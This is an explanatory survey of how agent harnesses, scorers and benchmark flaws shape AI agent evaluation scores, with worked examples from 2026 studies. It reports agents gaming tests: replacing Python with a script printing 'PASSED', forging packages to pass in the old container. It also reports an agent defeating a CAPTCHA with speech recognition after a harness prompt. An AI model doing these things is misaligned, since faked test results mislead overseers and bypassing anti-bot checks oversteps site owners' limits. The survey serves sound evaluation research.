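# How harnesses, scorers and trajectory logs shape the evaluation of open AI agents

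## What is an agent harness, and what does an agent's score measure?

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which researchers call the harness. The model takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can only request actions such as opening a file or running a program. The harness assembles the text the model receives, carries out its requests, and at some point ends the work. If a laboratory announces that its model fixed 70% of the bugs in a test set, that result depends on the harness as well as the model, and with a different harness the figure might have been 60% or 75%.

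Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks, when the models are of similar strength. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three harnesses and found that switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. Both papers start from the same basic view of what an agent is.

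### What belongs to the harness

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, represents an agent as a pair (m, h) of a model and a harness, where the harness is a set of three procedures. The first selects the instructions, tool descriptions and parts of the history that the model sees at each turn. The second processes the model's response, which includes sending tool calls to the right program and checking the output. The third determines when to stop. The study counts prompts, tool formats, retry rules, stopping rules and output limits as part of the harness. The tasks, the model's weights, the time limit and the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) are not part of it, so a fair comparison of harnesses keeps them fixed.

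Other definitions are more detailed or stricter. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the harness into six parts, including a store for files and notes and a layer that checks and restricts actions. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, counts software as a harness only if it runs a loop, gives the model tools that can change something outside it, chooses what enters the context based on the content of the task, and has at least one control that does not rely on the model following instructions. The condition about context looks too strict. It would exclude mini-SWE-agent, which does not manage context and halts an attempt when the history exceeds the context window. Yet Liu and Han found that mini-SWE-agent performed about as well as Claude Code, which is far more complex. The broad definition is better for measurement because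 any software between the model and the task can affect the score.

Many papers call the harness a "scaffold" instead. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines the scaffold as what the model works from (its instructions, tools and format) and the harness as the code that calls the model and handles its requests. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives a good reason not to make this distinction: in practice, the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents as the work proceeds.

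An open agent has model weights that anyone can download and harness code that is public. For example, Alibaba's downloadable model Qwen3.5-27B forms an open agent when it runs in OpenCode, a harness with public code, but not in Claude Code, because that harness's code is closed.

### Two programs, one name

The word "harness" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. Programmers have long used "test harness" for scripts that run code under controlled conditions, and machine-learning researchers borrowed the term for software that runs a model through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses both meanings and distinguishes them as "agent harness" and "evaluation harness". A clearer name for an evaluation harness is "evaluation framework", since it is the software that gives agents tasks, scores their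 work and saves the results.

Macedo distinguishes evaluation frameworks, which loop over tasks and collect scores, from agent harnesses, which loop within a single task, where each step depends on the result of the previous one. SWE-agent, which repairs software, is therefore an agent harness. The program that comes with the benchmark SWE-bench and checks the repairs is an evaluation framework, as is AlphaDiana, the system that Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built to compare open agents on reasoning questions.

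The harness and the benchmark are harder to separate in practice, because some code has to connect them. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A reader who saw only the lower score would blame the harness or the model for a fault in the adapter.

The agent loop predates the term "harness engineering". In 2022, ReAct, by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. In 2024, *SWE-agent* showed that redesigning the interface between model and computer could substantially raise scores on SWE-bench with the model unchanged. *AI Agents That Matter*, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, then warned that reporting scores without their cost or variance rewards the wrong things. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the term entered circulation only in February 2026,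 first in a passing mention by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto and then in a definition by Trivedy of the software company LangChain. Controlled comparisons soon followed, including *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which cites Harness-Bench and *The Scaffold Effect* as predecessors.

### One attempt from start to finish

An attempt is one try by one agent at one task. Zhou and colleagues describe an attempt turn by turn and use a symbol for each part.

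The harness H starts by building a prompt, p₁, from the task x, usually adding material such as general instructions and a list of tools. The model f replies with an output, o₁, which the harness classifies under its own rules. If the output counts as a final answer, the harness extracts the answer, ŷ, and the attempt ends.

Otherwise the harness tries to read an action, such as a shell command, from the reply. If the text does not parse, or the action is one the harness does not offer or permit, nothing runs. The model usually gets an error message back, though some errors end the attempt. If the action a₁ passes the check, the harness runs it in the environment, which is whatever the actions can read and change, typically an isolated container with its own files. The environment returns feedback r₁, such as a file listing, a test result or a crash report. The harness then updates its records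 and builds the next prompt, p₂, from the history it keeps.

This continues until the model gives a final answer, the run reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens, or an error ends it. If the model hasn't given an answer by then, the harness tries one last time to extract one from the record.

In compact form, the agent is

A = H ⊙ f

where ⊙ means that the harness wraps the model. The trajectory, the ordered record of an attempt with n turns, is

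τ = ((p₁, o₁, a₁, r₁), …, (pₙ, oₙ, aₙ, rₙ), ŷ)

with the action left empty on turns where nothing ran. After the attempt a scorer S compares the result with a reference y and returns the score s = S(x, y, ŷ, τ). The baseline that Zhou and colleagues call Direct fits the same scheme. There the harness shrinks to a minimal task prompt, the model responds once without tools, and the trajectory has a single turn.

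Harnesses that fit this scheme can still handle the same task differently. Zhou and colleagues traced one question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam through three harnesses, each running Qwen3.5-27B. In OpenClaw, a numerical routine failed, the harness returned the error to the model, and the model corrected its computation. ZeroClaw's rules blocked one command but allowed later ones. OpenCode ran the command and added its result to the history. All three attempts ended with option E, so their scores would be identical.

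Terms vary between papers. An attempt may be called a "trial" or "rollout", a trajectory a "transcript" or "trace", and a scorer a "grader" or "verifier".

### From attempts to a score

The scorer runs outside the agent, after the attempt. For a mathematics question, it compares the final answer with the reference answer. For a task that changes the environment, it has to check the environment itself. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the scorer checks whether the reservation exists in the database. Both kinds of task are verifiable, meaning that the scorer can determine whether the attempt succeeded from a reference answer, a set of tests or the final state of the environment.

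Models give different outputs on different tries, so evaluators often make several attempts per task. With k attempts each, Avg@k is the average share of correct attempts, and Pass@k is the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt. Take two invented agents with four attempts at each of two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Avg@4 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 of 4 correct | 0 of 4 correct | 4/8 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |
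| Agent B | 2 of 4 correct | 1 of 4 correct | 3/8 = 37.5% | 2/2 = 100% |

Agent A scores higher on Avg@4 and agent B on Pass@4. Which measure matters depends on the use. Pass@k suits a setting where someone can recognise the right result among several, as a programmer with a good test suite can. Without such a check, nobody can tell which of agent B's four attempts at task 2 is the correct one. Anthropic also describes a stricter measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. All these measures give the same score when there is only one attempt per task, as is the case for most published agent scores.

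An agent's score also depends on which attempts are included in the denominator. Liu and Han exclude attempts that an infrastructure fault destroyed, while Zhou and colleagues count runtime and evaluator failures on coding and terminal tasks as unsuccessful attempts. The same attempts could therefore yield two different percentages.

### Harnesses and benchmarks that recur

Six harnesses come up again and again in the studies of 2026.

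- OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people mostly operate through messaging apps. Its first version dates from November 2025.
- ZeroClaw is a small open-source assistant of the same family, which ZeroClaw Labs advertises as able to run on any operating system.
- OpenCode is an open-source coding agent for the terminal that works with models from many vendors, as Real Python's *OpenCode* describes it.
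- mini-SWE-agent gives the model one tool, a command line, and little else.
- Claude Code is Anthropic's closed-source coding product, with separate tools for files, searching and editing, a long system prompt, and automatic compaction (it shortens the conversation history when that grows too long).
- terminus-2 is a harness for terminal work, and Zhou and colleagues use it as their reference on Terminal-Bench 2.

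The benchmarks fall into question sets and working tasks.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school competition with whole-number answers. The 2026 edition, AIME 26, has 30 problems.
- GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the natural sciences, which experts wrote so that a web search would not give the answers away.
- Humanity's Last Exam collects very hard expert questions from many academic fields. Zhou and colleagues use a version with checkable answers, HLE-Verifiable.
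- SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real issue reports in popular Python projects. A repair passes if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others.
- Terminal-Bench sets technical jobs on the command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source. Its second version has 89 tasks.

### Three ways to read a score

A leaderboard typically shows one score next to a model's name. Zhang and colleagues observe that people read this score in three incompatible ways. They treat it as a measure of the model when they compare models across papers, as a sign of the field's progress on the benchmark, and as a measure of the agent when they choose what to deploy. Only the last reading is well defined.

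A benchmark score measures a model in a particular harness, not the model alone. Suppose one model scores 60% in one harness and 50% in another, while a rival scores 55% in both. The choice of harness then determines which model ranks higher. Rankings can change in this way when a harness helps one model more than another. Zhou and colleagues found that the ZeroClaw harness raised Gemma's scores on all five of their question sets and lowered Qwen's on all five. For some tasks and groups of models, harness effects may well be small or about equal across models, so that rankings carry over from one harness to another. Testing this requires scores for several models in several harnesses.

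The top score on a benchmark can rise over time because models improved, because harnesses improved, or because someone fitted a harness to those particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite a case on Terminal-Bench 2 in which changes to the prompt and the surrounding software raised an unchanged model's score from 52.8% to 66.5%. On a chart of record scores, that would look like almost 14 points of progress in AI, even though the model was the same and some of the gain may be chance.

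The score can still be read as a result for the agent, because the pair (M, H) is what worked on the tasks. But it applies only to one version of the harness and to the settings and limits of that run. Popular harnesses put out more than two releases a day, by a count that Liu and Han cite, and their own runs of Claude Code spanned several releases. A second run would also give a somewhat different number. The score depends on the scorer too. If the scorer rejects a correct answer because of its format, the agent's score drops even though the agent solved the problem.

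## When can a scorer be trusted to say that an answer is right?

A verifiable task gives the scorer something to check against, but the scorer can still get individual cases wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. A scorer can therefore err by rejecting a right result or by accepting a wrong one.

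In a comparison of harnesses, the main worry is that scoring errors affect one harness more than another. If a scorer rejects more of one harness's right answers, that harness will score lower even when the agents solve the same number of tasks.

### Kinds of scorer and their errors

The simplest scorer compares the text of the agent's answer with a reference answer. In AlphaDiana, Zhou and colleagues put both into a standard form and mark the attempt correct if they are identical. Exact matching suits GPQA-Diamond, where the answer is the letter of an option, but it can reject a correct free-form answer, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2".

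On multiple-choice questions, exact matching also accepts lucky guesses. GPQA-Diamond offers four options, so an agent that works out 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest should score about 70%. If it can rule out two wrong options before each guess, it should score about 80%. The harness can therefore change the score even with the same model. If a harness hits its step limit on 8% of the questions and returns nothing, it misses the two points or so that blind guesses would have added. Guessing hardly matters on AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999.

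For mathematics, Zhou and colleagues use scorers that extract the final answer from the response and check whether it has the same value as the reference, so "0.5" and "1/2" both pass. This avoids many wrong rejections, but the extraction step can pick up the wrong number, and the comparison can fail on an expression it cannot parse. A loose numerical tolerance would also accept 3.14 where the exact answer is π.

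Software tests run the agent's code and check what it does. They can accept any implementation that behaves correctly, but they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Dan and colleagues describe a task that called for a new cache, a store for data that a program will need again. The tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that saved nothing would have passed. Tests that depend on a detail the instructions leave open, such as the name of a function, can also reject correct results.

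A final-state check, like the one for the flight reservation, accepts any route to the right result, which is useful for terminal tasks that can be done in many ways. But the agent has controlled the environment and may have changed things the scorer relies on. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the container that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without editing any source code, by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Their revised version copies the agent's changes into a fresh container and runs the tests there. Logs have also shown agents forging software packages that passed in the old container and failed in the new one.

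A fixed rule may not work for a report, an explanation or a piece of research, so evaluators turn to a judging model. In AlphaDiana, the judge receives the task, the reference, the answer and a fixed rubric, and the framework records its prompt and settings. Judges can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and their error rates change with each new model. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many of the errors in policy research papers judging models found. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five errors in six, and in July one model found 99% in papers with a single error. That model would rarely accept a flawed paper of this kind, but we don't know how often it would object to a sound one, because the study measured false alarms with a different model.

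### How scoring errors change a comparison

Let p be the share of tasks on which an agent truly succeeds, n the share of right results that the scorer rejects, and f the share of wrong results that it accepts. Then

observed score = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f

The first term counts right results that pass, and the second counts wrong results that pass anyway.

Suppose two agents use the same model but different harnesses. Both get the right result on 70% of tasks, and the scorer accepts no wrong results, so f = 0. It rejects 2% of the first agent's right results and 8% of the second's, perhaps because the second harness returns answers in a less regular format. The first agent scores 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6%, and the second scores 0.70 × 0.92 = 64.4%. A reader would see a harness effect of 4.2 points where there is none. Running more tasks or attempts would only measure this false difference more precisely,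 not remove it.

Errors that are the same for both agents do a different kind of damage. The formula can be rewritten as

observed score = f + p(1 − n − f)

so any true gap between two agents shrinks by the factor 1 − n − f. As long as n and f add up to less than 1, the better agent still comes out ahead, but its lead looks smaller and is harder to tell from chance.

That factor can be well below 1. VentureBeat reported an audit by Datacurve, the company behind the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve drew 30 tasks from its own benchmark and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. At SWE-Bench Pro's error rates, an agent that truly succeeds on 70% of tasks would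 score 55.8%, and a true lead of 10 points would shrink to under 7. At DeepSWE's rates, the same agent would score 69.3%. The exact rates deserve some doubt because Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result and treated a model's verdict as the truth. Later audits by other teams confirmed that SWE-Bench Pro had serious problems.

With estimates of n and f, one can also work back from the score to the true success rate:

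p = (observed score − f) / (1 − n − f)

Getting those estimates requires checking both passes and failures by hand, separately for each harness. For a study of agents' errors, Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of 60 trajectories from the 4,566 that scorers had recorded as failures. Six contained a correct or equivalent answer, and nine more could not be settled.

The rate n is a share of the right results, not of the failures, so it isn't necessarily 10% when a tenth of the failures are really right. If an agent scores 60% and a tenth of its failures are really right, the scorer has rejected 4 of every 64 right results, and n is about 6%. We can't take an error rate for any one agent from the sample of 60, because it mixed models, benchmarks and harnesses. But wrong rejections were common enough in it to matter when harnesses differ by only a few points.

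### A test of answer extraction

The harness could easily affect the errors a scorer makes when extracting answers. A model that replies once to a short prompt will usually end with a clearly marked answer, but after many turns of tool use it may give its answer in the last line of a summary.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by scoring their saved outputs twice, once with their normal answer extractor and once with a stricter version. The normal extractor looks for a boxed or explicitly labelled answer. If it finds neither, it takes the final line or the final whole number. The strict version drops these two fallbacks. They kept the model outputs, references and scorers the same.

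Of the 72 scores in the test, 61 did not change, including every score on GPQA-Diamond and HLE-Verifiable. The test covered three models, each in Direct mode and in three harnesses, with six scores for each combination. The largest changes were on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems with short answers. The table gives the changes on that benchmark, in points, under strict extraction.

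| | Direct | OpenClaw | ZeroClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | −1.25 | −2.50 | −4.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −1.00 | −1.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

For Qwen, the choice of extractor shifts the comparison between OpenCode and Direct by 4 points, or 16 problems, which is almost the same size as the false effect in the worked example. For Kimi, the shift is 1.25 points in the opposite direction, so no single correction for OpenCode would fix both comparisons.

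The test doesn't establish which extractor is more accurate. The strict extractor was wrong to reject answers that were right but had no box, and the normal extractor was wrong to accept any response whose last number matched the reference only by chance. The normal extractor is probably more accurate, because sixteen chance matches seem unlikely, though some could occur if the answers were short, such as 1 or 2. Strictness is also defensible if the instructions clearly asked for a box, because following them is then part of the task. Reading the disputed answers would settle most of this.

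### When the reference answer is wrong

A scorer that extracts and compares answers perfectly can still grade them wrongly if the answer key is faulty. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts reviewed each question, answer and worked solution. Several leading models then made eight attempts at the question, and a second group of experts weighed the evidence. The team verified 668 questions without changes, revised and certified another 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the revised questions had faults only in the worked solution, which the usual scoring ignores.

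One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model fills both roles. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the answer key had a rate below 1 because different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers. A model that correctly answered 1 therefore lost the point.

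Models gained 7–10 points on average on the corrected benchmark, and 30–40 points on the questions whose statement or answer had changed. The overall ranking of the models stayed the same, but some gaps between them changed. On the changed questions, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 11 points to 1.5 after the corrections, so the faulty questions had hurt DeepSeek's score more. Zhai and colleagues note that models can get credit for matching a wrong answer in a faulty key, which may explain part of the difference.

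Some of the improvement may come from the method of correction, which used model answers as evidence of which questions were faulty. This could have biased the revised keys towards answers that models tend to give. But experts made the final decisions, and errors like the one about speculative decoding are obvious once pointed out, so this bias is unlikely to account for a gain of 30 points.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

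OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen tasks from the original SWE-bench for unfair tests and vague instructions. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks.

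The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforced a detail of the original solution. In a task from the Python tool Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One task came from a change that had fixed three problems in a mathematics library. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

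OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%, and tasks outside the audit may also have flaws. That is still well above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

A model that saw the original fix in training can also pass unfair tests by recalling details that the task description does not make clear. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests depended on a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed knowledge of the release notes that had introduced it. This is a severe problem for comparisons between models. It matters less when two harnesses are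 compared on the same model, since both runs draw on the same memory, but it can push both scores so high that little room remains for a difference.

Prompts can also change how often a scorer wrongly rejects an answer. Epoch AI tells the model not to modify the tests. A harness without that instruction could score lower, because a model might rename a method, update the tests to match, and then fail the original tests even though its repair is sound.

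OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers counted 249. The engineers more often found tests that let incomplete work pass.

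Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI then repaired the benchmark. They changed 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. The table sorts these tasks by their main defect.

| Defect | Effect on scoring | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests depend on an unstated requirement | Rejects right results | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Rejects right results | 10 | 5 |
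| Fault in the scoring scripts or container | Rejects right results | 228 | 19 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Accepts wrong results | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Makes the task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Other | Mixed | 15 | 6 |

For 223 of the repaired tasks, the team changed only the files that run the tests, read their output or list which tests count. Many of these changes prevented crashes and timeouts that would have affected only some attempts, so the repairs don't show that two thirds of the old scores were wrong.

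The team's rule was to fix instructions and never rewrite a test to match them, because a weaker test would change what the benchmark measures. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution then had to solve the task from the new instructions. One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. The tests required the program to list "Sample", but the instructions didn't say to drop ".app" from "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task in earlier runs. After the team added the missing sentence, all five systems it tested solved it.

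The team also confirmed that the reference solution passes all 642 tasks and that an empty patch fails all of them. This check is easy to run on any benchmark, but it covers only two of the many patches an agent might submit.

### An error that depended on the harness

The repaired benchmark still produced scoring errors that affected some harnesses but not others. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, a harness with separate tools for reading, searching and editing. Some tasks need Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. OpenCode and Pi gave the agent a different copy of Node from the one the scorer used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a compiled module with its own copy, and the scorer crashed when it reached that module.

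All 13 attempts counted as failures. Seven were under Pi, six under OpenCode and none under mini-SWE-agent. They are a tiny part of the study's 5,778 attempts, but five of them came from Kimi K3 in Pi and lowered its score there by up to 0.8 points. Kimi K3 scored 1.7 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, where the fault affected two of its attempts. If all seven of Kimi K3's affected attempts would otherwise have passed, the gap without the fault would have been about 1.2 points.

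Unlike the runs behind the study's main results, these were scored in the same container the agent had used. A fresh container probably would not have included the rebuilt module. The mismatch shows why the scorer needs to be checked separately for each harness, even on a benchmark that experts have just spent hundreds of hours repairing.

### What verifiable tasks leave out

Even a scorer that made no errors would measure only what its rule covers. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that coding benchmarks miss much of what makes software good. Tests check local behaviour but do not detect duplicated code, poor structure or changes that will make the next change harder, so an agent can pass every test with work that a reviewer would immediately reject.

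METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches and decide whether they would merge them. The maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed the tests. They also reviewed the original human solutions, which gives a baseline for how strict they were. The newest models in the sample were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the results may not hold for the agents of late 2026. But a test suite leaves out the same things whoever writes the code, so the objection to relying on tests doesn't depend on the models.

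Gorinova and colleagues also cite acceptance rates of 35–64% for agents' proposed changes in real projects, compared with benchmark scores above 70%. This comparison is weaker because the tasks differ and maintainers reject changes for many reasons besides quality.

The best reply is that comparing harnesses requires checkable results. Harnesses often differ by only a few points, and detecting such differences takes thousands of attempts scored under the same rule. The harness study by Dan and colleagues had almost twenty times as many attempts as METR's maintainers had patches to review. Reviewers also disagree with one another, which adds noise when measuring such small differences. And a comparison does not need a complete measure of quality. If two harnesses produce equally clean code, leaving cleanliness out of the score does not affect the difference between them.

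That last condition can fail, because a harness that pushes the model to keep editing until every test passes might raise the score but produce code that nobody wants to maintain. A sensible evaluation would run tests on every attempt and have reviewers judge a sample from each harness without knowing which one produced it. Gorinova and colleagues also suggest improving the tests by checking general properties over many inputs or comparing several independent implementations. Such tests depend less on one reference solution. Judging the code's design reliably is harder, and they regard it as the central open problem.

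In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a rule for published scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset of the tasks. For a comparison of harnesses, it should also include the scorer's error rates for each harness, since an average over all of them would hide differences like the one the Node mismatch produced.

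## How does a harness change what the same model achieves?

If a scorer treats two harnesses alike, a gap between their scores comes from chance or from something the harnesses did differently. But harnesses can behave quite differently without changing the score. In the example that Zhou and colleagues traced, Qwen3.5-27B chose the same option in OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, even though a computation crashed in OpenClaw and a command was blocked in ZeroClaw.

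If OpenClaw had stopped at the crash instead of returning the error, or if ZeroClaw had dropped the blocked command without reporting the block to the model, the model might have failed a question it was able to answer.

### Failures that never reach the model

*Finding the Right Fit* describes an attempt that failed in this way. The task, from a benchmark of general terminal work called TUA-Bench, was to move a text box in an image. Kimi K3 ran a script in the image editor GIMP but left out the command that closes the program, so GIMP kept waiting for input. Pi's shell tool has no default time limit and the model had not set one, so the call hung until the attempt ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file.

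Kimi K3 made the same mistake in openJiuwen, an agent framework that the study's team used to build a coding agent. The shell there stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model worked out that its script never quit GIMP, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it, and finished after 11 minutes. The model was lucky that the image had been saved, but it could look for the file only because the timeout had revealed a problem.

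Pi sets no time limit on shell commands, and 34 attempts in Pi on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4 got stuck in a final command that never returned. This matters less for a model that sets its own limits. GPT-6 Astra set one on 56–67% of its shell calls in Pi, and Pi was its best harness on two of the study's three benchmarks.

A harness can also end an attempt too early. OpenHands, an open platform for software agents, stops an attempt when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. It stopped 55 attempts this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was calling the edit tool without the text to insert. Only one of these attempts scored above zero. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but sent the same faulty call four times, and OpenHands stopped the attempt before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. The rule saves tokens when a model is truly stuck,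 but here a clearer error message might have saved the attempt.

### Responses cut off at the output limit

Harnesses usually limit the length of a single response, and a model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it has taken any action. Liu and Han found many such cases when they ran Qwen3.8-27B on 447 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The OpenCode harness limited each response to 32,000 tokens and did not prompt the model to continue after a cutoff. A cut-off response was the last step in 34 attempts, of which 33 failed and 32 left the code unchanged.

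Claude Code had even more cut-off responses, 66 in 52 attempts. It prompted the model to continue after 64 of them, and only one attempt ended at the limit. Attempts with a cut-off response passed 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the others.

OpenCode scored 8–9 points below the other two harnesses on these tasks, and the cut-offs probably explain only part of that gap. If the 34 cut-off attempts had passed as often as OpenCode's other attempts (76%), its score would have been between 5 and 6 points higher. That is probably an overestimate, since tasks that make a model reason for so long tend to be hard.

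Liu and Han also tested the explanation directly. They took 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a cut or without editing anything, and ran each one twice more with and without Claude Code's prompt to continue. The pass rate was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. More than half of the attempts succeeded even without the prompt, mainly because the model often didn't reach the limit the second time. In another test, on 73 tasks, they raised the limit to 131,000 tokens. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which could also be chance (p = 0.076).

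The logs show that a cut-off almost certainly ends an attempt in OpenCode. They don't show that cut-offs explain the whole deficit, part of which may have come from an unlucky run.

According to *Finding the Right Fit*, when a response is cut off, Pi ends the attempt, while OpenHands continues. openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to go on. Of the 100 attempts it resumed this way, 48 scored above zero.

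### Histories that outgrow the context window

Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified in different harnesses. In mini-SWE-agent, which does not compact the history, 11 attempts overflowed the model's window of 131,000 tokens. Claude Code and OpenCode compacted the history at about 78,000 tokens, and each lost at most one attempt to overflow.

Most of mini-SWE-agent's overflows happened on tasks that the model was going to fail anyway. On the harder tasks, it lost 11 of 45 attempts to overflow, but the other harnesses passed only three of those 11 tasks. Recovering all three would have added 6.7 points. On the 447 easier tasks, it overflowed 18 times, and recovering the six tasks that another harness passed would have added 1.3 points.

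Context management matters much more when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a coding harness called Yuj on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The plain version sends the model the whole conversation and stops when the window is full. Once the prompt fills half the window, the managed version starts to shorten all but the four newest tool results. It keeps only the beginning and end of each, with less text the older the result is. In one attempt, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The harness keeps the full text but no longer sends it to the model.

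The table shows the number of tasks solved at three window sizes. The last column gives the change in the average share of required tests that the agent fixed, a measure that includes partial repairs.

| Context window (tokens) | Plain | Managed | Change in tests fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 of 169 | 72 of 169 | +21.1 points |
| 43,008 | 76 of 169 | 87 of 169 | +6.4 points |
| 262,144 | 102 of 169 | 101 of 169 | −0.3 points |

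With the smallest window, the managed version solved 34 tasks that the plain version failed, and failed five that the plain version solved. Such a split would almost never happen by chance. With the largest window, fewer than 1% of attempts ran out of room, and the advantage disappeared. The plain version solved 59 fewer tasks with the smallest window than with the largest, and management made up 29 of that difference, or about half.

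Lewis then used the same settings with three other models at the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25, although Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

The managed version also prompted the model to change course when it kept repeating a failing command or reading without editing, and it corrected or blocked a few commands that predictably cause trouble. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of shortening. But shortening probably accounted for much of the difference, because the model could read more than twice as much before half of its attempts ran out of room without a single edit.

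The plain version is also a weak baseline. It stops when the window is full, as mini-SWE-agent does, whereas most commercial harnesses compact the history. Lewis did not test the managed version against model-written summaries, and made only one attempt per task with each version. The result is best read as an estimate of how much management helps compared with none when a model has a very small window. It is relevant to people who run open models on modest hardware, but provides little evidence about a leading model with a window of several hundred thousand tokens.

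The result on FeatureBench, where agents add features to existing software, does not fit this pattern. The managed version fixed 31% of the required tests and the plain version 24%, even with the largest window. Both solved just five of 183 tasks. The two versions came from different stages of Yuj's development, so this comparison is less controlled than the others.

Harnesses also differ in who decides when to compact the context. In *CTXAgent* (2026), the model calls a compaction tool itself. Claude Opus 5.5 did this three or four times per session, always between problems, and its context never exceeded 80,000 tokens. In Claude Code, the same model's context reached 277,000 tokens on the same sessions without any compaction.

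### Who takes each step

*Finding the Right Fit* labels each important step in a trajectory as taken by the model unprompted, by the model after a message from the harness, or by the harness itself. For example, the harness acts by itself when OpenHands ends an attempt because of repeated errors, and the model acts after a message when openJiuwen prompts it to finish a cut-off response.

The study applied these labels to ten pairs of attempts on Terminal-Bench 4. In each pair, the same model attempted the same task, once in OpenHands and once in Pi. The attempts contained 192 error messages or other signs of failure that the agent could act on, and the model responded to 180 of them without being asked. It usually diagnosed the error or patched the code, which fixed the problem in 116 of 133 cases. At least in this small sample, the harness rarely repaired anything, and its main contribution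 was to pass signs of failure to the model.

Prompts from the harness occasionally determine the outcome. In one TUA-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to solve it in each of three harnesses. Pi and DeepSeek's harness ended the attempt there, with a score of zero. openJiuwen twice sent a standard message to continue working. The model then installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and earned full marks.

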